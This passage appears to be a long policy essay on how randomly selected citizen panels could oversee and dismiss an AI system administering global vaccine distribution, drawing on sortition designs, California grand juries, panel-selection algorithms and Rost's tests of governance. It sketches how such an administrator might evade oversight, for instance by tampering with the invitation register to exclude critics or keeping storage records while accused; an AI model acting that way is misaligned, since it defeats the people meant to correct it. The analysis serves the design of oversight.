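Bagg's reasoning also applies to setting goals. He suggests that citizens' assemblies, such as those in Ireland on same-sex marriage and abortion, work best when they evaluate concrete items that outside groups have raised. A panel could likewise choose between two or three complete statements of how to allocate scarce vaccine, each with its own advocate. *What Should Sortition Actually Be Used For?* (2026) proposes a similar process for legislation, in which temporary panels would hear the strongest competing cases, judge a proposal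 that others had drafted, and dissolve.

That proposal would also let several panels judge the same question separately. If each panel had an 80 per cent chance of being right and their errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94 per cent of the time. Sharp disagreement among the five would suggest that something had gone wrong earlier, perhaps in the evidence. But agreement would not show that the evidence was sound, because five panels given the same false storage records might all reach the same wrong conclusion.

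### An executive that answers to panels

In 2014 two American advocates of sortition, David Schecter and Terry Bouricius, described how a panel would choose or remove the head of a government, which neither Guerrero nor Bagg does. They summarise the scheme in *Paper about sortition and the executive branch*, a post on the blog Equality by Lot. The scheme assumes a legislature that Bouricius had already designed. The newDemocracy Foundation's *Multi-Body Sortition* explains that separate panels in this legislature choose the issues, develop the bills and vote on them, some serving for years and some only briefly. Schecter and Bouricius call their scheme an idealised design. They wanted a system that would work if it were set up, and did not address how to set it up.

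Their chief executive resembles the hired manager who runs many American cities. He or she carries out policy, gives advice and proposes options when the legislature asks. The executive cannot veto legislation or issue executive orders, and department heads cannot write regulations unless the legislature lends them that power for a stated purpose and period. Most people would want an AI administrator to behave much like this. They admit that the line between policy and administration is often unclear, and an AI that schedules every ship would cross it daily.

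Five kinds of panel supervise the executive.

| Panel | Length of service | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring panel | Until it has filled one post | Chooses the chief executive; other hiring panels confirm the department heads whom the chief executive picks |
| Performance review panel | Not stated; reviews are periodic | Compares results with the plan and budget, orders corrections, can begin a dismissal |
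| Accountability jury | Short, like a criminal jury | Decides whether to dismiss; hears appeals from department heads whom the chief executive has fired |
| Rules council | Three years, a third replaced each year | Writes the procedures for hiring, firing and review |
| Oversight council | Three years, a third replaced each year | Checks that everyone follows the procedures; can refer cases to the review panels and juries |

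The rules council draws its members from people who have already served on another panel and so know how the procedures work in practice. It takes no part in hiring or firing, because people who are about to decide a case have a much stronger incentive than others to write rules that favour the outcome they want. Each of these panels would have its own professional staff, separate from the executive's.

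The same reasoning explains why the people who dismiss a chief executive cannot choose the next one. If they could, anyone who wanted the post for themselves or a friend would have a reason to bribe them to remove a good incumbent. Even honest members might be tempted to judge an executive harshly because they preferred someone else. Schecter and Bouricius therefore divide the process among three groups. A review panel can only start a dismissal, an accountability jury can only decide it, and a new hiring panel fills the vacancy.

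Supplying the AI system that administers the world would be worth an enormous amount to a company. Call this value *V*. If the jury that dismissed the old system could also name the new one, a company that corrupted the jury would gain *V*. If a separate panel chooses among *n* equally good candidates, the same company can expect only *V*/*n*. This separation removes nine-tenths of the reward when there are ten candidates, but none of it when there is only one other capable system, because everybody knows in advance which system will be chosen. The rule therefore protects the incumbent from a corrupt dismissal only if there are several real alternatives.

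The economist Paul Frijters, in *Appointing public officials by sortition*, proposes citizen juries only for hiring. A separate jury of twenty citizens would fill each senior post in Australia's public sector, from hospitals to the national broadcaster. The jurors would have a budget and could use any method they liked, and their names would stay secret until they had decided. Frijters rejected oversight juries because they would need to watch an institution for a long time, which would make them worth corrupting, and because a jury with the power to fire politicians would sometimes be visibly wrong. A few foolish appointments would do less damage, he argues, because many appointments are foolish already and hardly anybody notices. This argument is reasonable for hundreds of fairly small posts, but it does not apply to a single appointment that covers the whole world.

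The Schecter and Bouricius post sets no term limits and expects that a good executive might serve for decades. Several readers objected that such a person would easily outmanoeuvre newcomers drawn by lot, and would in time develop interests of his or her own. Schecter and Bouricius answered that their executive owes no favours to donors or parties, has no power over policy and faces regular review. Both objections become more serious when the executive is an AI. It would start with the advantage in knowledge that a human executive takes decades to build up, and it would have read the record of every earlier review.

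The other objection was that a review panel might punish an executive for carrying out a policy its members dislike, because they have not sat through the debates of the panels that made it. In the vaccine case, reviewers might condemn an administration that had followed its rule exactly, because the rule itself was harsh on regions without refrigerators. A prudent executive would then follow the uninformed opinions of reviewers instead of the considered decisions of lawmakers. The design partly addresses this by tying reviews to a written plan and budget.

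### California's civil grand juries

Nobody has built the 2014 design, but California has a working counterpart to part of it. Each of the state's 58 counties has a grand jury that investigates local government, and these juries issue about 900 reports a year, according to the California Grand Jurors' Association. The fullest account of the juries' effect is *California's Civil Grand Juries and Prison Conditions 2007–2017* (2020), by the legal scholars Adeleye, Oakes and Killingley.

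A jury has 23 members in counties of at least four million people, 11 in the smallest, and 19 everywhere else. Members serve for a year and receive expenses and a small stipend. People volunteer, a judge makes a shortlist, and a lottery picks the final members from it. Since the work can take four or five days a week, most jurors are retired. Over ten years in Los Angeles County, 221 of 230 jurors were over 55 and two were under 45. A lottery among people a judge has already selected gives less protection against capture than an honest draw from the whole population.

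The juries can examine public records, issue subpoenas, take evidence under oath and hire experts. They choose most of their own subjects, though the law requires them to inquire into the county's jails every year. They cannot order anybody to carry out their recommendations, but elected officials must respond within 60 days and the governing bodies of public agencies within 90 days (Contra Costa County Superior Court, *Grand Jury Reports*). Officials must accept each finding or explain why they disagree, and must state whether they have carried out each recommendation, will do so by a certain time, or need to study it further, according to *Background information for Civil Grand Jury Report* (2018).

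The Marin County Civil Grand Jury (2023) counted the replies to its predecessor's 16 recommendations. Agencies said they had acted or would act in 54 per cent of the replies, agreed to consider the matter further in 32 per cent, and refused in 14 per cent. The count relies on the agencies' own statements, and promising to act is easy. Later juries can check whether officials kept their promises, but are not required to.

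Adeleye and colleagues used a harder test. They read ten years of jury reports from 15 counties, about 150 in all, and found 25 civil rights lawsuits over jail conditions in nine of those counties. They checked whether juries in the two years before each problem arose had warned of it, and whether later juries had learned from it. Some juries were stern critics of their sheriffs, while others were "naïve cheerleaders for failing facilities". Even within Los Angeles County, one jury made 138 inspections in a year and another made 56. In Mendocino County, a prisoner died in the jail in 2014, and the county later paid $5 million over the death. The juries of that year and the years that followed documented no visit to the jail.

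The test is a little unfair to the juries because it counts the disasters that led to lawsuits and leaves out any that a timely report prevented. It does show that amateurs with subpoena power can find serious faults in an institution they do not run, and that whether they look depends heavily on who is serving. If each year's panel were free to decide how hard to look, scrutiny of an automated administration would vary in the same way, and the administration would be able to predict this. A simple improvement would be to have a separate rules council set a minimum number of inspections.

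Grand juries can also begin the removal of an official. At least 12 of the 19 members must agree to an accusation of misconduct, and a separate trial jury then decides the case. California thus keeps accuser and judge apart, as Schecter and Bouricius recommend. In the best-known recent case, a jury found Laurie Smith, the sheriff of Santa Clara County, guilty on every count, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's Office's *District Attorney Brooke Jenkins Announces Former Santa Clara County Sheriff Laurie Smith*. The procedure is rare and slow. Smith's conviction came almost eleven months after the accusation. The San Mateo County grand jury's accusation against Sheriff Christina Corpus in June 2025 was only the second in that county, according to the Palo Alto Daily Post's *Grand jury returns 'accusation' against sheriff*. County supervisors had referred the matter to the jury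 seven months earlier, according to the San Mateo County District Attorney's Office's *Civil Grand Jury Returned Accusation* (2025). The jury heard 32 witnesses, and Corpus was entitled to remain in office until any trial ended, as KTVU's *San Mateo County Sheriff receives civil grand jury accusation of misconduct* reported.

### The vaccine case under the 2014 design

Suppose a world authority adopts the Schecter and Bouricius design and a hiring panel has appointed an AI system as chief administrator. The legislative panels have written the vaccine rule, a plan and a budget, and the region waits the eleven weeks.

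Some review panels would follow a department, some a community and some an issue, so together they would look at a result from three directions. If health care failed completely in a region of six million people, the panel for the health department might find nothing wrong, because the region holds less than a thousandth of the world's population and the failure would hardly change the worldwide figures. The panel for the region would see the failure at once. This is a strength of the design, because an administration that served almost everybody well could otherwise neglect a small population indefinitely.

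The regional panel could order a correction, such as supplying portable refrigerators, and tell the planners that the rule disadvantages places without cold storage. If it suspected a more serious problem, it could start dismissal proceedings. The five hundred citizens would then sit as an accountability jury, hear both sides and decide. Meanwhile, the oversight council would check that the regional panel had received the records it was entitled to see.

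Under this design, residents cannot bring the case themselves. They must persuade a review panel or the oversight council to bring it, whereas in Athens any accuser could hand in a written accusation. A reader of the original post suggested adding a similar right of accusation. The vaccine case supports this suggestion, because the complaint would go no further if the region's review panel were lazy, as some Californian juries have been.

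A second gap concerns the weeks before the verdict. An accused sheriff who stays in office can pressure deputies. Similarly, the AI administrator would still keep the storage records and decide how many doses the complaining region received. The rules council would need to require someone else to take over both tasks while an accusation was pending.

### What it would mean to dismiss an AI

A panel that dismisses a human executive replaces one person with another, but dismissing an AI administrator could mean at least three different things.

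Engineers might retrain the system so that it no longer does what the jury condemned. This is the least disruptive remedy if the fault is small and well understood, but the jury could not carry it out or easily tell whether it had worked. A jury that prescribed the changes would also be designing the system's successor, which the separation of powers was meant to prevent. It would be safer for the jury to state what the system did wrong and for a hiring panel to treat the retrained system as a new candidate.

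If the authority replaced the system with a different one, a hiring panel could test the candidates in a way that employers of humans can't. It could give each candidate the information the old system had in the first of the eleven weeks and compare where each would have sent the doses. The panel would have to design the test carefully, because a candidate trained on accounts of the case might just give the answer the panel hoped for.

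To replace an AI administrator, the panels would have to define what they have dismissed. A company could make small changes to a rejected system and submit it again, or copies of the system could go on working in other departments, so the jury's order would have to cover copies and closely related systems as well as the one at the top. If a single model ran every department, that order would remove the chief executive, the department heads and the clerks on the same day, which no city has ever done when firing its manager. The 2014 design assumes that these are different people who can watch one another. If they are all copies of one model, the chief executive has no real choice of department heads, and the panels that confirm them are approving the same candidate repeatedly.

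As a third option, the jury could withdraw part of the system's mandate, such as its authority over vaccines in one region or over storage records everywhere, and leave the rest in place. This could be routine with software, whereas it is awkward with a human executive, who stays in the job and may resent losing a power. It also suits a jury's limited knowledge, because members need only decide that they no longer trust the system with a certain job and don't have to know how to repair it.

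The right choice among these remedies depends on where the fault lies. Human executives conventionally take the blame regardless. A minister may resign over a subordinate's mistake, and the resignation can satisfy the public and warn the next minister. If a rule that ignored refrigerators caused the delay, a new AI would follow the same rule and produce the same delay, so the legislative panels would need to change the rule. If technicians had entered false storage figures, the system might have decided correctly from the data it had. An accountability jury that could only dismiss or keep the AI would get both cases wrong, so it should also be able to send a case back to the panel that set the goal.

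In the 2014 design, dismissed department heads can appeal, partly out of fairness to them. An AI might have no claim to fairness, but the jury would still need to hear a competent defence of it. Otherwise, jurors could easily blame the AI for a bad outcome that no administrator could have avoided.

However the administrator is dismissed, someone has to take over its work immediately. When a city loses its manager, a deputy can fill in for a few months. But if the world had relied on one system for a generation, there might be no people left who knew how to route two billion doses. A jury that knew this would be reluctant to dismiss the system, whatever the evidence against it. Dismissal would remain a practical option only if spare systems or trained human staff handled some real deliveries every year.

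## Drawing a panel from the whole world, and the scale of past attempts

A panel that can dismiss the world's administrator cannot be more independent than the lottery that fills its seats. In principle, a lottery for *k* seats in a population of *n* gives everyone a *k*/*n* chance of selection, which is about one in 16 million for 500 seats and 8.2 billion people. In practice, most people who are invited decline, and this causes much of the difficulty in drawing a panel.

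### From invitation to panel

Organisers hold two lotteries. They first invite thousands of randomly chosen people to volunteer, then draw the panel at random from those who do. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) gives the figures for Climate Assembly UK, which had 110 seats. Its organisers wrote to 30,000 households with about 60,000 eligible people in them, and 1,715 of those people volunteered, or 2.9 per cent. Rates between 2 and 5 per cent are typical.

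People who accept an invitation differ from those who refuse. In the British case, people who were highly educated, older, urban, male or non-white were more likely to volunteer. Only four volunteers said they were not at all concerned about climate change, too few for the second lottery to fill the 6.5 seats that matched that group's share of the population. The organisers would have needed to send far more letters.

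Organisers set quotas so that the panel doesn't copy the skew of the pool. Quotas are minimum and maximum numbers of members for each sex, age group, region, level of education and so on. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a panel of 40 that might need between 19 and 21 women. A program called a selection algorithm then runs the second lottery so that the panel meets every quota.

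Some people selected for a panel drop out before it meets. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, compared dropout in 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in insecure housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates, so a panel selected to meet its quotas could miss them once it convened. Organisers keep alternates on standby but have to choose them before they know who will be missing. The paper's method uses data from past assemblies to estimate each member's chance of dropping out, simulates many possible sets of absentees, and picks the alternates who would, on average, bring the panel closest to its quotas. On data from real assemblies, it restored the balance better than the usual rules of thumb, with fewer alternates.

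### Choosing among the volunteers

Quotas still leave an enormous number of possible panels, and how one is chosen affects who has a real chance of serving. Suppose a population has two equal groups, and 4 per cent of those invited from the first group accept but only 1 per cent from the second. If 5,000 people in each group receive letters, 200 from the first and 50 from the second will volunteer. Giving every volunteer an equal chance at 50 seats would result in about 40 seats for the first group and 10 for the second.

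The 2020 method by Flanigan and colleagues weights each volunteer by one divided by the probability that such a person volunteers. Volunteers from the reluctant group, where 1 per cent volunteer, therefore count four times as much as those from the willing group, where 4 per cent do. Each group then gets 25 seats, which gives a volunteer from the willing group a one-in-eight chance of a seat and a volunteer from the reluctant group a one-in-two chance. Everyone who is sent a letter has the same 0.5 per cent chance of a seat, because 4 per cent of one-eighth equals 1 per cent of one-half.

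This correction gives the reluctant group its proper share of seats, but those seats still go to people who volunteered. If the group's few volunteers are the ones who trust the government, the 25 members drawn from them will trust it too. An oversight jury is especially prone to this problem, because trust in the administration may well determine who accepts an invitation to judge it. Organisers could add a quota for trust, but they would need a reliable survey to set it and enough distrustful volunteers to fill it.

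A different method deals only with selection from the pool. It raises the lowest chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second lowest, and so on. Organisers had already used it for more than 40 panels when Flanigan and colleagues published it in 2021. In one pool, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4 per cent. The older software gave at least one volunteer a chance of no more than 0.03 per cent, while the new method gave everyone at least 2.6 per cent. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when organisers must also correct the skew of the pool.

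The 2021 method builds a fairly short list of panels and draws one of them, so most of the panels that would satisfy the quotas can never be chosen. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, instead give every panel that meets the quotas the same chance. This is called maximum-entropy selection, because entropy measures how unpredictable a draw is. Anyone can understand the principle, which is to draw the required number of volunteers at random, check the quotas, and start again if the group fails. Repeating the draw until a group passes would take far too long, so the algorithm counts the valid panels and uses the counts to pick one at random directly. It succeeded on 78 of 86 real selection problems and failed on some with unusually many quotas.

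Maximum-entropy selection gives volunteers less equal chances than the 2021 method. Across 47 real cases, the lowest chance of selection averaged 3.4 per cent under maximum entropy and 8 per cent under the 2021 method. But maximum-entropy selection leaves the organisers no discretion once they have set the quotas. It also reduces what volunteers can gain by lying about their characteristics, which they report themselves. In theory, a group of liars in a large pool could make their own selection almost certain under the 2021 method. Under certain assumptions, maximum-entropy selection limits this advantage as far as any method can.

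For a world panel, I would worry more about a weakness that all the methods share.

In at least half of those 47 cases, somebody in the pool was almost certain to get a seat, usually because a quota required a kind of person who was rare among the volunteers. A briber who saw the pool's data could approach that person before the draw, and an administration with records on everybody could easily do the same. Each extra quota therefore makes a panel more representative but also more predictable.

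### What a few hundred people can represent

The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so five hundred people represent eight billion about as precisely as they represent eight million. If a group makes up a share *p* of humanity, a purely random panel of *k* people includes nobody from it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. If opinion is evenly split, the panel's split will fall within 1.96 × √(0.25/*k*) of the true one 95 per cent of the time.

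| Panel size | Chance of missing a group that forms 1% of humanity | 95% margin on an even split | Expected seats for a country of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 10 points | 0.12 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 4 points | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3 points | 1.2 |

These margins matter most in close cases. Suppose 52 per cent of humanity, after hearing the evidence, would find that the administration broke its vaccine rule. A random panel of 100 would lean the other way about one time in three, and a panel of 500 nearly one time in five. If 60 per cent would find against the administration, a panel of 100 would lean the other way only about one time in fifty. Bagg's oversight juries could therefore be fairly small if they needed a large majority for a verdict, though a high threshold would also protect an administration that deserved to lose.

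Small places are poorly represented at any of these sizes. If the region that waited eleven weeks has six million people, it can expect 0.37 of 500 seats and has about a 69 per cent chance of getting none. The residents' case would probably be heard entirely by people who had received their vaccine on a different schedule. That may help impartiality, but the panel would have to rely entirely on witnesses to learn about the region's roads and refrigerators.

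A panel of 100 is too small to guarantee a seat for each of the United Nations' 193 member states. With 500 seats the guarantee is possible, but a resident of a country of 10,000 people would have about 1,600 times the average person's chance of serving.

Kalaycı and Micha (2026), in *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies*, suggest sharing seats over time instead. In their example, one group makes up half the population, another a quarter, and two more an eighth each. A panel of four has two seats for the first group, one for the second, and one that both small groups have an equal claim to. With two panels in succession, each small group can have that seat once. Their algorithms can do this for more complicated populations while giving every individual the same chance of serving. But the guarantee of representativeness weakens exponentially with the number of panels if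 each panel must be representative both alone and combined with all earlier ones. It does not weaken if only the combination of all panels so far has to be representative.

Taking turns suits a standing assembly that sets goals, since a group left out this year can reopen the question next year. It does little for a group with a complaint before an oversight jury, because next year's jury will hear a different case.

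### Who runs the draw

All this arithmetic assumes that the organisers can reach everybody. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (Gölz, Maly and colleagues, 2025) describes how much their reach depends on who keeps the population register. The Nordic countries have central registers, from which organisers can sample residents directly. Britain and the United States have none, so organisers use postal lists, and American lists under-represent rural areas and households that are Hispanic or do not speak English. In Germany and Italy, municipalities keep the registers, and organisers have to ask each one for access.

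The organisers of a German assembly on nutrition wanted to send 20,000 letters to no more than 80 municipalities while giving every resident of the country an equal chance of receiving one. They can do this by having the lottery pick small places rarely and sending many letters to those it picks. A village of 1,000 people should receive about a quarter of a letter on average, so the organisers can send it 100 letters if it is picked about once in 400 draws. Many municipalities are reluctant to let organisers sample more than about a tenth of their residents, which limits how many letters each can receive.

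An automated administration that delivers vaccines to everyone would presumably keep a central register of the whole world, which would be the easiest list to sample from and the most dangerous. Suppose half of humanity would rule against the administration, and the system that sends the invitations loses half of their letters. Critics would then make up only a third of the people who received an invitation, and a panel of 500 would almost never have a majority of them. The panel could still meet its quotas for age, sex and region. A human clerk would struggle to work out who the critics were, but an administration that reads everyone's complaints could make a good guess.

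Organisers already know how to hold the final draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan and colleagues helped to convert the selection algorithm's result into a list of 1,000 panels, numbered 000 to 999. Lottery machines drew three digits in front of the volunteers, who could each see on a screen how many of the panels included them. De Azevedo and Gölz show that maximum-entropy selection needs a longer list. With 10,000 panels and 1,000 volunteers, there is a 99 per cent probability that every volunteer's chance of selection is within 2.5 percentage points of the intended value, which is a fairly large margin if the typical chance is 5 per cent.

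Lottery machines offer no protection if somebody has already tampered with the pool. A draw that outsiders could check from the beginning might work like this:

1. Regional registrars who do not answer to the administration close their lists on the same day. Each publishes a digital fingerprint of its list, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single entry.
2. Several parties that distrust one another each seal a random number, and then they open the numbers together in public. A formula combines the numbers to decide who gets an invitation. Nobody can steer the result as long as one party chose its number honestly and kept it secret.
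3. Residents check that their own entries are on the list, and auditors repeat the calculation.
4. Independent carriers deliver the invitations, and auditors contact some of the people invited to confirm that the letters arrived.
5. The organisers announce the quotas before they see the pool, and lottery machines choose the panel.

People missing from the register may not know to complain. Auditors could look for them by interviewing people at random, on the street or at home, and checking whether the register lists them. If 0.3 per cent of people are missing, a check of 1,000 people has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. But 0.3 per cent of humanity is about 25 million people, so auditors would need a much larger check to rule out the removal of a few million known critics.

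A briber could use a public list of volunteers and panels to find out whom to approach, so volunteers would have to be able to check their own entries without seeing anyone else's name. The Athenians avoided this problem by drawing jurors on the day of the trial.

### The first global assemblies

The organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly, a citizens' assembly on the climate and ecological crisis, had no register of the world's population, so they first drew places. According to their own summary, Global Assembly (2022), an algorithm chose 100 points on the map. The organisers looked for a community organisation within 200 kilometres of each point, and each organisation recruited four to six possible members. A final lottery picked one person per point so that the group resembled humanity in age, sex, education, geography and attitude to climate change. Ninety-nine people took part, and 98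 stayed to the end. They met online for 68 hours over twelve weeks.

This avoids the danger of a central register but gives the local organisations considerable influence. Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), in *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, found that the organisations often had to improvise. Stopping strangers in the street did not suit high-crime areas, and a random choice meant little in communities where everyone knew each other. The final lottery therefore drew from people somebody had already picked, as it does for California's grand juries. This risk is tolerable when the local organisations have no stake in the result, but it would be serious if the administration being judged funded them.

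The evaluators also found that members' opinions were less diverse than their backgrounds. Most members called for fairer and faster climate action. Hardly anyone questioned economic growth or doubted that climate change was real. Curato and colleagues suggest that the experts may have narrowed the discussion, so the lottery was not necessarily at fault.

Language was another difficulty. Members talked in small groups with others in nearby time zones, and local hosts or translators interpreted for them. Twenty languages make 190 possible pairs, so an assembly can rarely translate directly between all of them. The Global Assembly used English as its common language, and translation quality varied, which may have kept some members from expressing their views fully. Some also faced power cuts, poor connections or the danger of going out in the evening. The evaluators focused their interviews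 on disadvantaged members, which probably makes these problems look more common than they were across the assembly.

The project raised $972,535, short of its target of $1.2 million. That is about $9,800 per member, though some of the money went to local events and art. No institution had asked for the assembly or promised to act on its conclusions. Its members presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow, but Curato and colleagues concluded that it had trouble influencing negotiations and policy.

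A second global assembly met from 17 January to 14 March 2026. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) reports that it had 105 members and fourteen three-hour online sessions, 42 hours in all. Its organisers also drew points on a map, weighted by population, and slightly over-represented regions threatened by climate change. The members were to recommend changes in how people grow, share and eat food. Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others backed the permanent body behind the assembly at its launch in 2024. Patel and Wilson had expected that body to begin deliberating on AI in early 2026, but the assembly that opened that January took up food instead.

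The second attempt, five years after the first, was almost the same size and had fewer hours of discussion. The organisers of the first had hoped that by 2030 more than ten million people a year would take part in a permanent global assembly, mostly through local events. About 1,300 people joined such events in 2021.

### Larger consultations and assemblies on AI

The European Commission has convened citizens' panels on subjects including food waste and mobility. These resemble a panel attached to a government more closely than the global assemblies do, because the Commission also prepares European laws. But the panels only advise the Commission, which chooses whether to convene them.

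Companies have reached far more people. Landemore describes a forum that Meta ran in 2022 with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, in which nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries discussed harassment in virtual reality in small online groups. Meta held two more forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with over 1,000 participants, on questions such as what chatbots should disclose to users and how long companies should keep data. The first forum is good evidence that thousands of people in many countries can deliberate together if organisers divide them into small groups. It is much weaker evidence that they can act as overseers, because Meta chose a question about its own product and kept the decision for itself.

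Anthropic's 2023 experiment had a more direct effect on an AI system. With the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, the company gathered principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. In some areas the model was less biased than one trained on the company's own principles. By Landemore's account, however, a small internal team wrote the company's next constitution, published in January 2026, with advice from the model and a few outside experts but no public participation.

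The assembly closest in subject to the vaccine case was also one of the smallest. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends considering how their county government should use AI. They discussed bias, accuracy, transparency and the environmental effects of data centres, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. Snohomish was then the largest American jurisdiction to have held such an assembly. The assembly's members advised officials about tools the officials would still control, and did not judge whether any particular use of AI had been proper.

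### The objection from small scale

Very few of the many citizens' assemblies held so far resemble what a world authority would need. According to the OECD's *Innovative public participation*, the organisation's database covers 733 cases from 34 countries, but 96 per cent of them took place in OECD member states. The format has therefore rarely been tried in poor countries or under authoritarian governments, where most of humanity lives.

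The number of participants is also modest. The OECD counted 716 cases in OECD countries between 1979 and 2023, in which governments involved just over 80,000 randomly selected people. That is fewer than 2,000 people a year across 28 countries, while Athens alone enrolled 6,000 jurors every year. Of the 148 cases between 2021 and 2023, 70 per cent were local or regional. The OECD's yearly count peaked at 62 cases in 2021. *2025 review* (2026) reports a separate and evidently broader German count, with 58 citizens' assemblies launched or completed in Germany alone in 2025, down from a peak of 76 in 2022.

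Sampling arithmetic largely answers the complaint that assemblies are too small to speak for a large population. The stronger objection is that almost all past assemblies were temporary, gave only advice and dealt with one subject. There are exceptions to each of these limits. The number of assemblies with a permanent legal or customary basis, such as the citizens' council in East Belgium, rose from 22 to 41 between 2020 and 2023, and assemblies in Ireland led to changes in the constitution. But an overseer of the world's administration would have to be permanent, have binding powers and deal with every subject, and no assembly has combined all three.

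Defenders can answer that trial juries also began small and never needed to grow. A country with twice as many trials seats twice as many juries of the same size. On this view, the world could copy a panel that works as many times as necessary instead of building one giant assembly.

A worldwide system of panels would be large, but not absurdly so. If the authority seated one panel of 500 each year for every million people, to hear complaints like the one about the vaccine, it would need 8,200 panels with 4.1 million members in total, or about one person in 2,000. At the Global Assembly's cost per member, the panels would cost about $40 billion a year, or $5 for each person on Earth.

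Refusals would be harder to deal with than money. Climate Assembly UK contacted about 545 people for every seat. At that rate, organisers would have to invite 2.2 billion people a year, more than a quarter of humanity. They would need only about 140 million invitations if they seated every volunteer, but then they could not correct for differences between the volunteers and the population. Trial courts avoid most of this problem because they can summon jurors and punish those who stay away. A world authority could also make service compulsory, but it would be risky to let the administration punish absent jurors when their job is to judge it.

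Using many panels also works best when their cases are separate. One burglar's acquittal rarely affects another's trial, but regions that share a limited supply of vaccine compete for the same doses. A panel in one region could find that 100,000 doses sent to a neighboring region should have come to its own, while the neighbor's panel found that they had gone to the right place. Some other body would have to reconcile the verdicts, and it would have much more power than either panel.

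The authority also cannot divide every decision into local cases. It has one chief administrator, and hundreds of verdicts about late deliveries do not settle whether to dismiss that administrator. Many panels could vote on the question, and twenty panels of 500 would reduce the sampling margin to one percentage point. But none of these assemblies has attempted such a task. California's grand juries come closer when they inspect jails, though people, rather than an AI, run those jails.

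## Whether ordinary people can judge a more capable administration

Grand jurors who inspect a jail can recognise a filthy cell, and usually a poor excuse for it. They lack the sheriff's training, but they know what a sheriff is trying to do and reason in much the same way. Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed, without stating it, that rulers and ruled have roughly equal mental abilities. An AI administration might be so much more capable than its overseers that this assumption no longer holds, in which case Rost expects several of the usual safeguards to fail.

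### Rost's six tests

Rost draws six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and an arrangement has to pass all of them. Rost first shows how each test works by applying it to an existing institution whose overseers know less than the experts they oversee, but not so much less that oversight is hopeless. Rost then applies all six to an imagined superintelligent system with a limited job, such as checking that countries follow a treaty, in a world where human governments keep most of their powers.

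| Test | What it asks | Existing example | Result for the superintelligent system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the reasons for its power? | A secret sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Must it explain itself, and can anyone penalise it? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, with six-month terms | Depends on technical progress |
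| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest what it does? | European Commission | Fails; needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it do only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' right to object to EU bills | Fails; better design might help |
| Resilience | Does the rest of government keep working if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails; better design might help |

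Rost calls the four failures structural because they would appear in any version of the arrangement. Relying on one system creates a single point of failure, though several systems that check one another could make government more resilient. Limits on the system's job tend to erode, since it can always show that it would do the next job better too, and legislatures will be tempted to hand that job over. Independent courts that enforce the limits might slow the erosion.

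The failures of legitimacy and non-domination are harder to repair. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power needs a justification that all reasonable citizens could accept, and people can't accept reasons they can't follow. Rost distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. The Wisconsin algorithm was opaque because its developer claimed a trade secret, and disclosure would have fixed that. Disclosure would not help if the reasoning contained steps that no human could follow. Non-domination is Philip Pettit's idea that people are unfree whenever someone has uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. The usual remedy is to reform the institution that holds the power, but this power comes from the capability gap, which would survive any such reform.

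In ordinary government, legitimacy, accountability and non-domination work as separate checks. A central bank may be hard to understand and still answer to legislators, who question its governors and can replace them. Rost expects all three checks to fail together when the administration is far more capable than the people judging it. People can understand its reasons, evaluate its performance and contest its decisions only if they can form an independent view of what it is doing. Suppose three checks each catch a serious fault 70 per cent of the time. If they work independently, all three miss it in 2.7 per cent of cases (0.3³), but if they all depend on one ability that fails 30 per cent of the time, all three miss it in 30 per cent of cases.

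American courts and legislators have faced a milder form of this problem for more than a century. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how those who could not understand the science behind expert agencies' decisions increasingly checked procedure instead of substance. Justice John Paul Stevens admitted during deliberations over a pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A panel that could check only procedure could confirm that the administration had filed its storage records on time without knowing whether the region had any refrigerators. Caputo hopes that AI will let overseers examine substance again by translating technical material and pointing out the assumptions behind a decision.

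Rost's argument is strongest when nobody can judge a decision separately from the reasoning behind it, but many decisions can be judged that way. Finding the best vaccine schedule for eight billion people may take a search that no human could follow, but the administration's reason for one region's delay, a lack of cold storage, can be stated in a sentence. Rost concedes that if opacity is the only problem, the failure of legitimacy becomes a technical problem that progress might solve. Much therefore depends on how often a panel can judge a decision without retracing the administration's reasoning.

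### Condorcet's jury theorem

Size is one of the oldest defences of lay judges. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered a group that votes by majority on a question with one right answer. An odd number *n* of jurors vote independently, and each is right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is

Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*),

where *k*, the number of jurors who are right, runs from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors from *n*. Condorcet's jury theorem says that this probability climbs towards certainty as the jury grows if *p* is above one-half, and sinks towards zero if *p* is below it.

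If 501 jurors vote independently and each is right 55 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98.8 per cent of the time. On average 276 of them vote correctly, which is 25 more than a majority requires, and that number typically varies by only about 11. If each juror is right 45 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 1.2 per cent of the time. A large jury therefore magnifies its members' slight tendency to be right or wrong.

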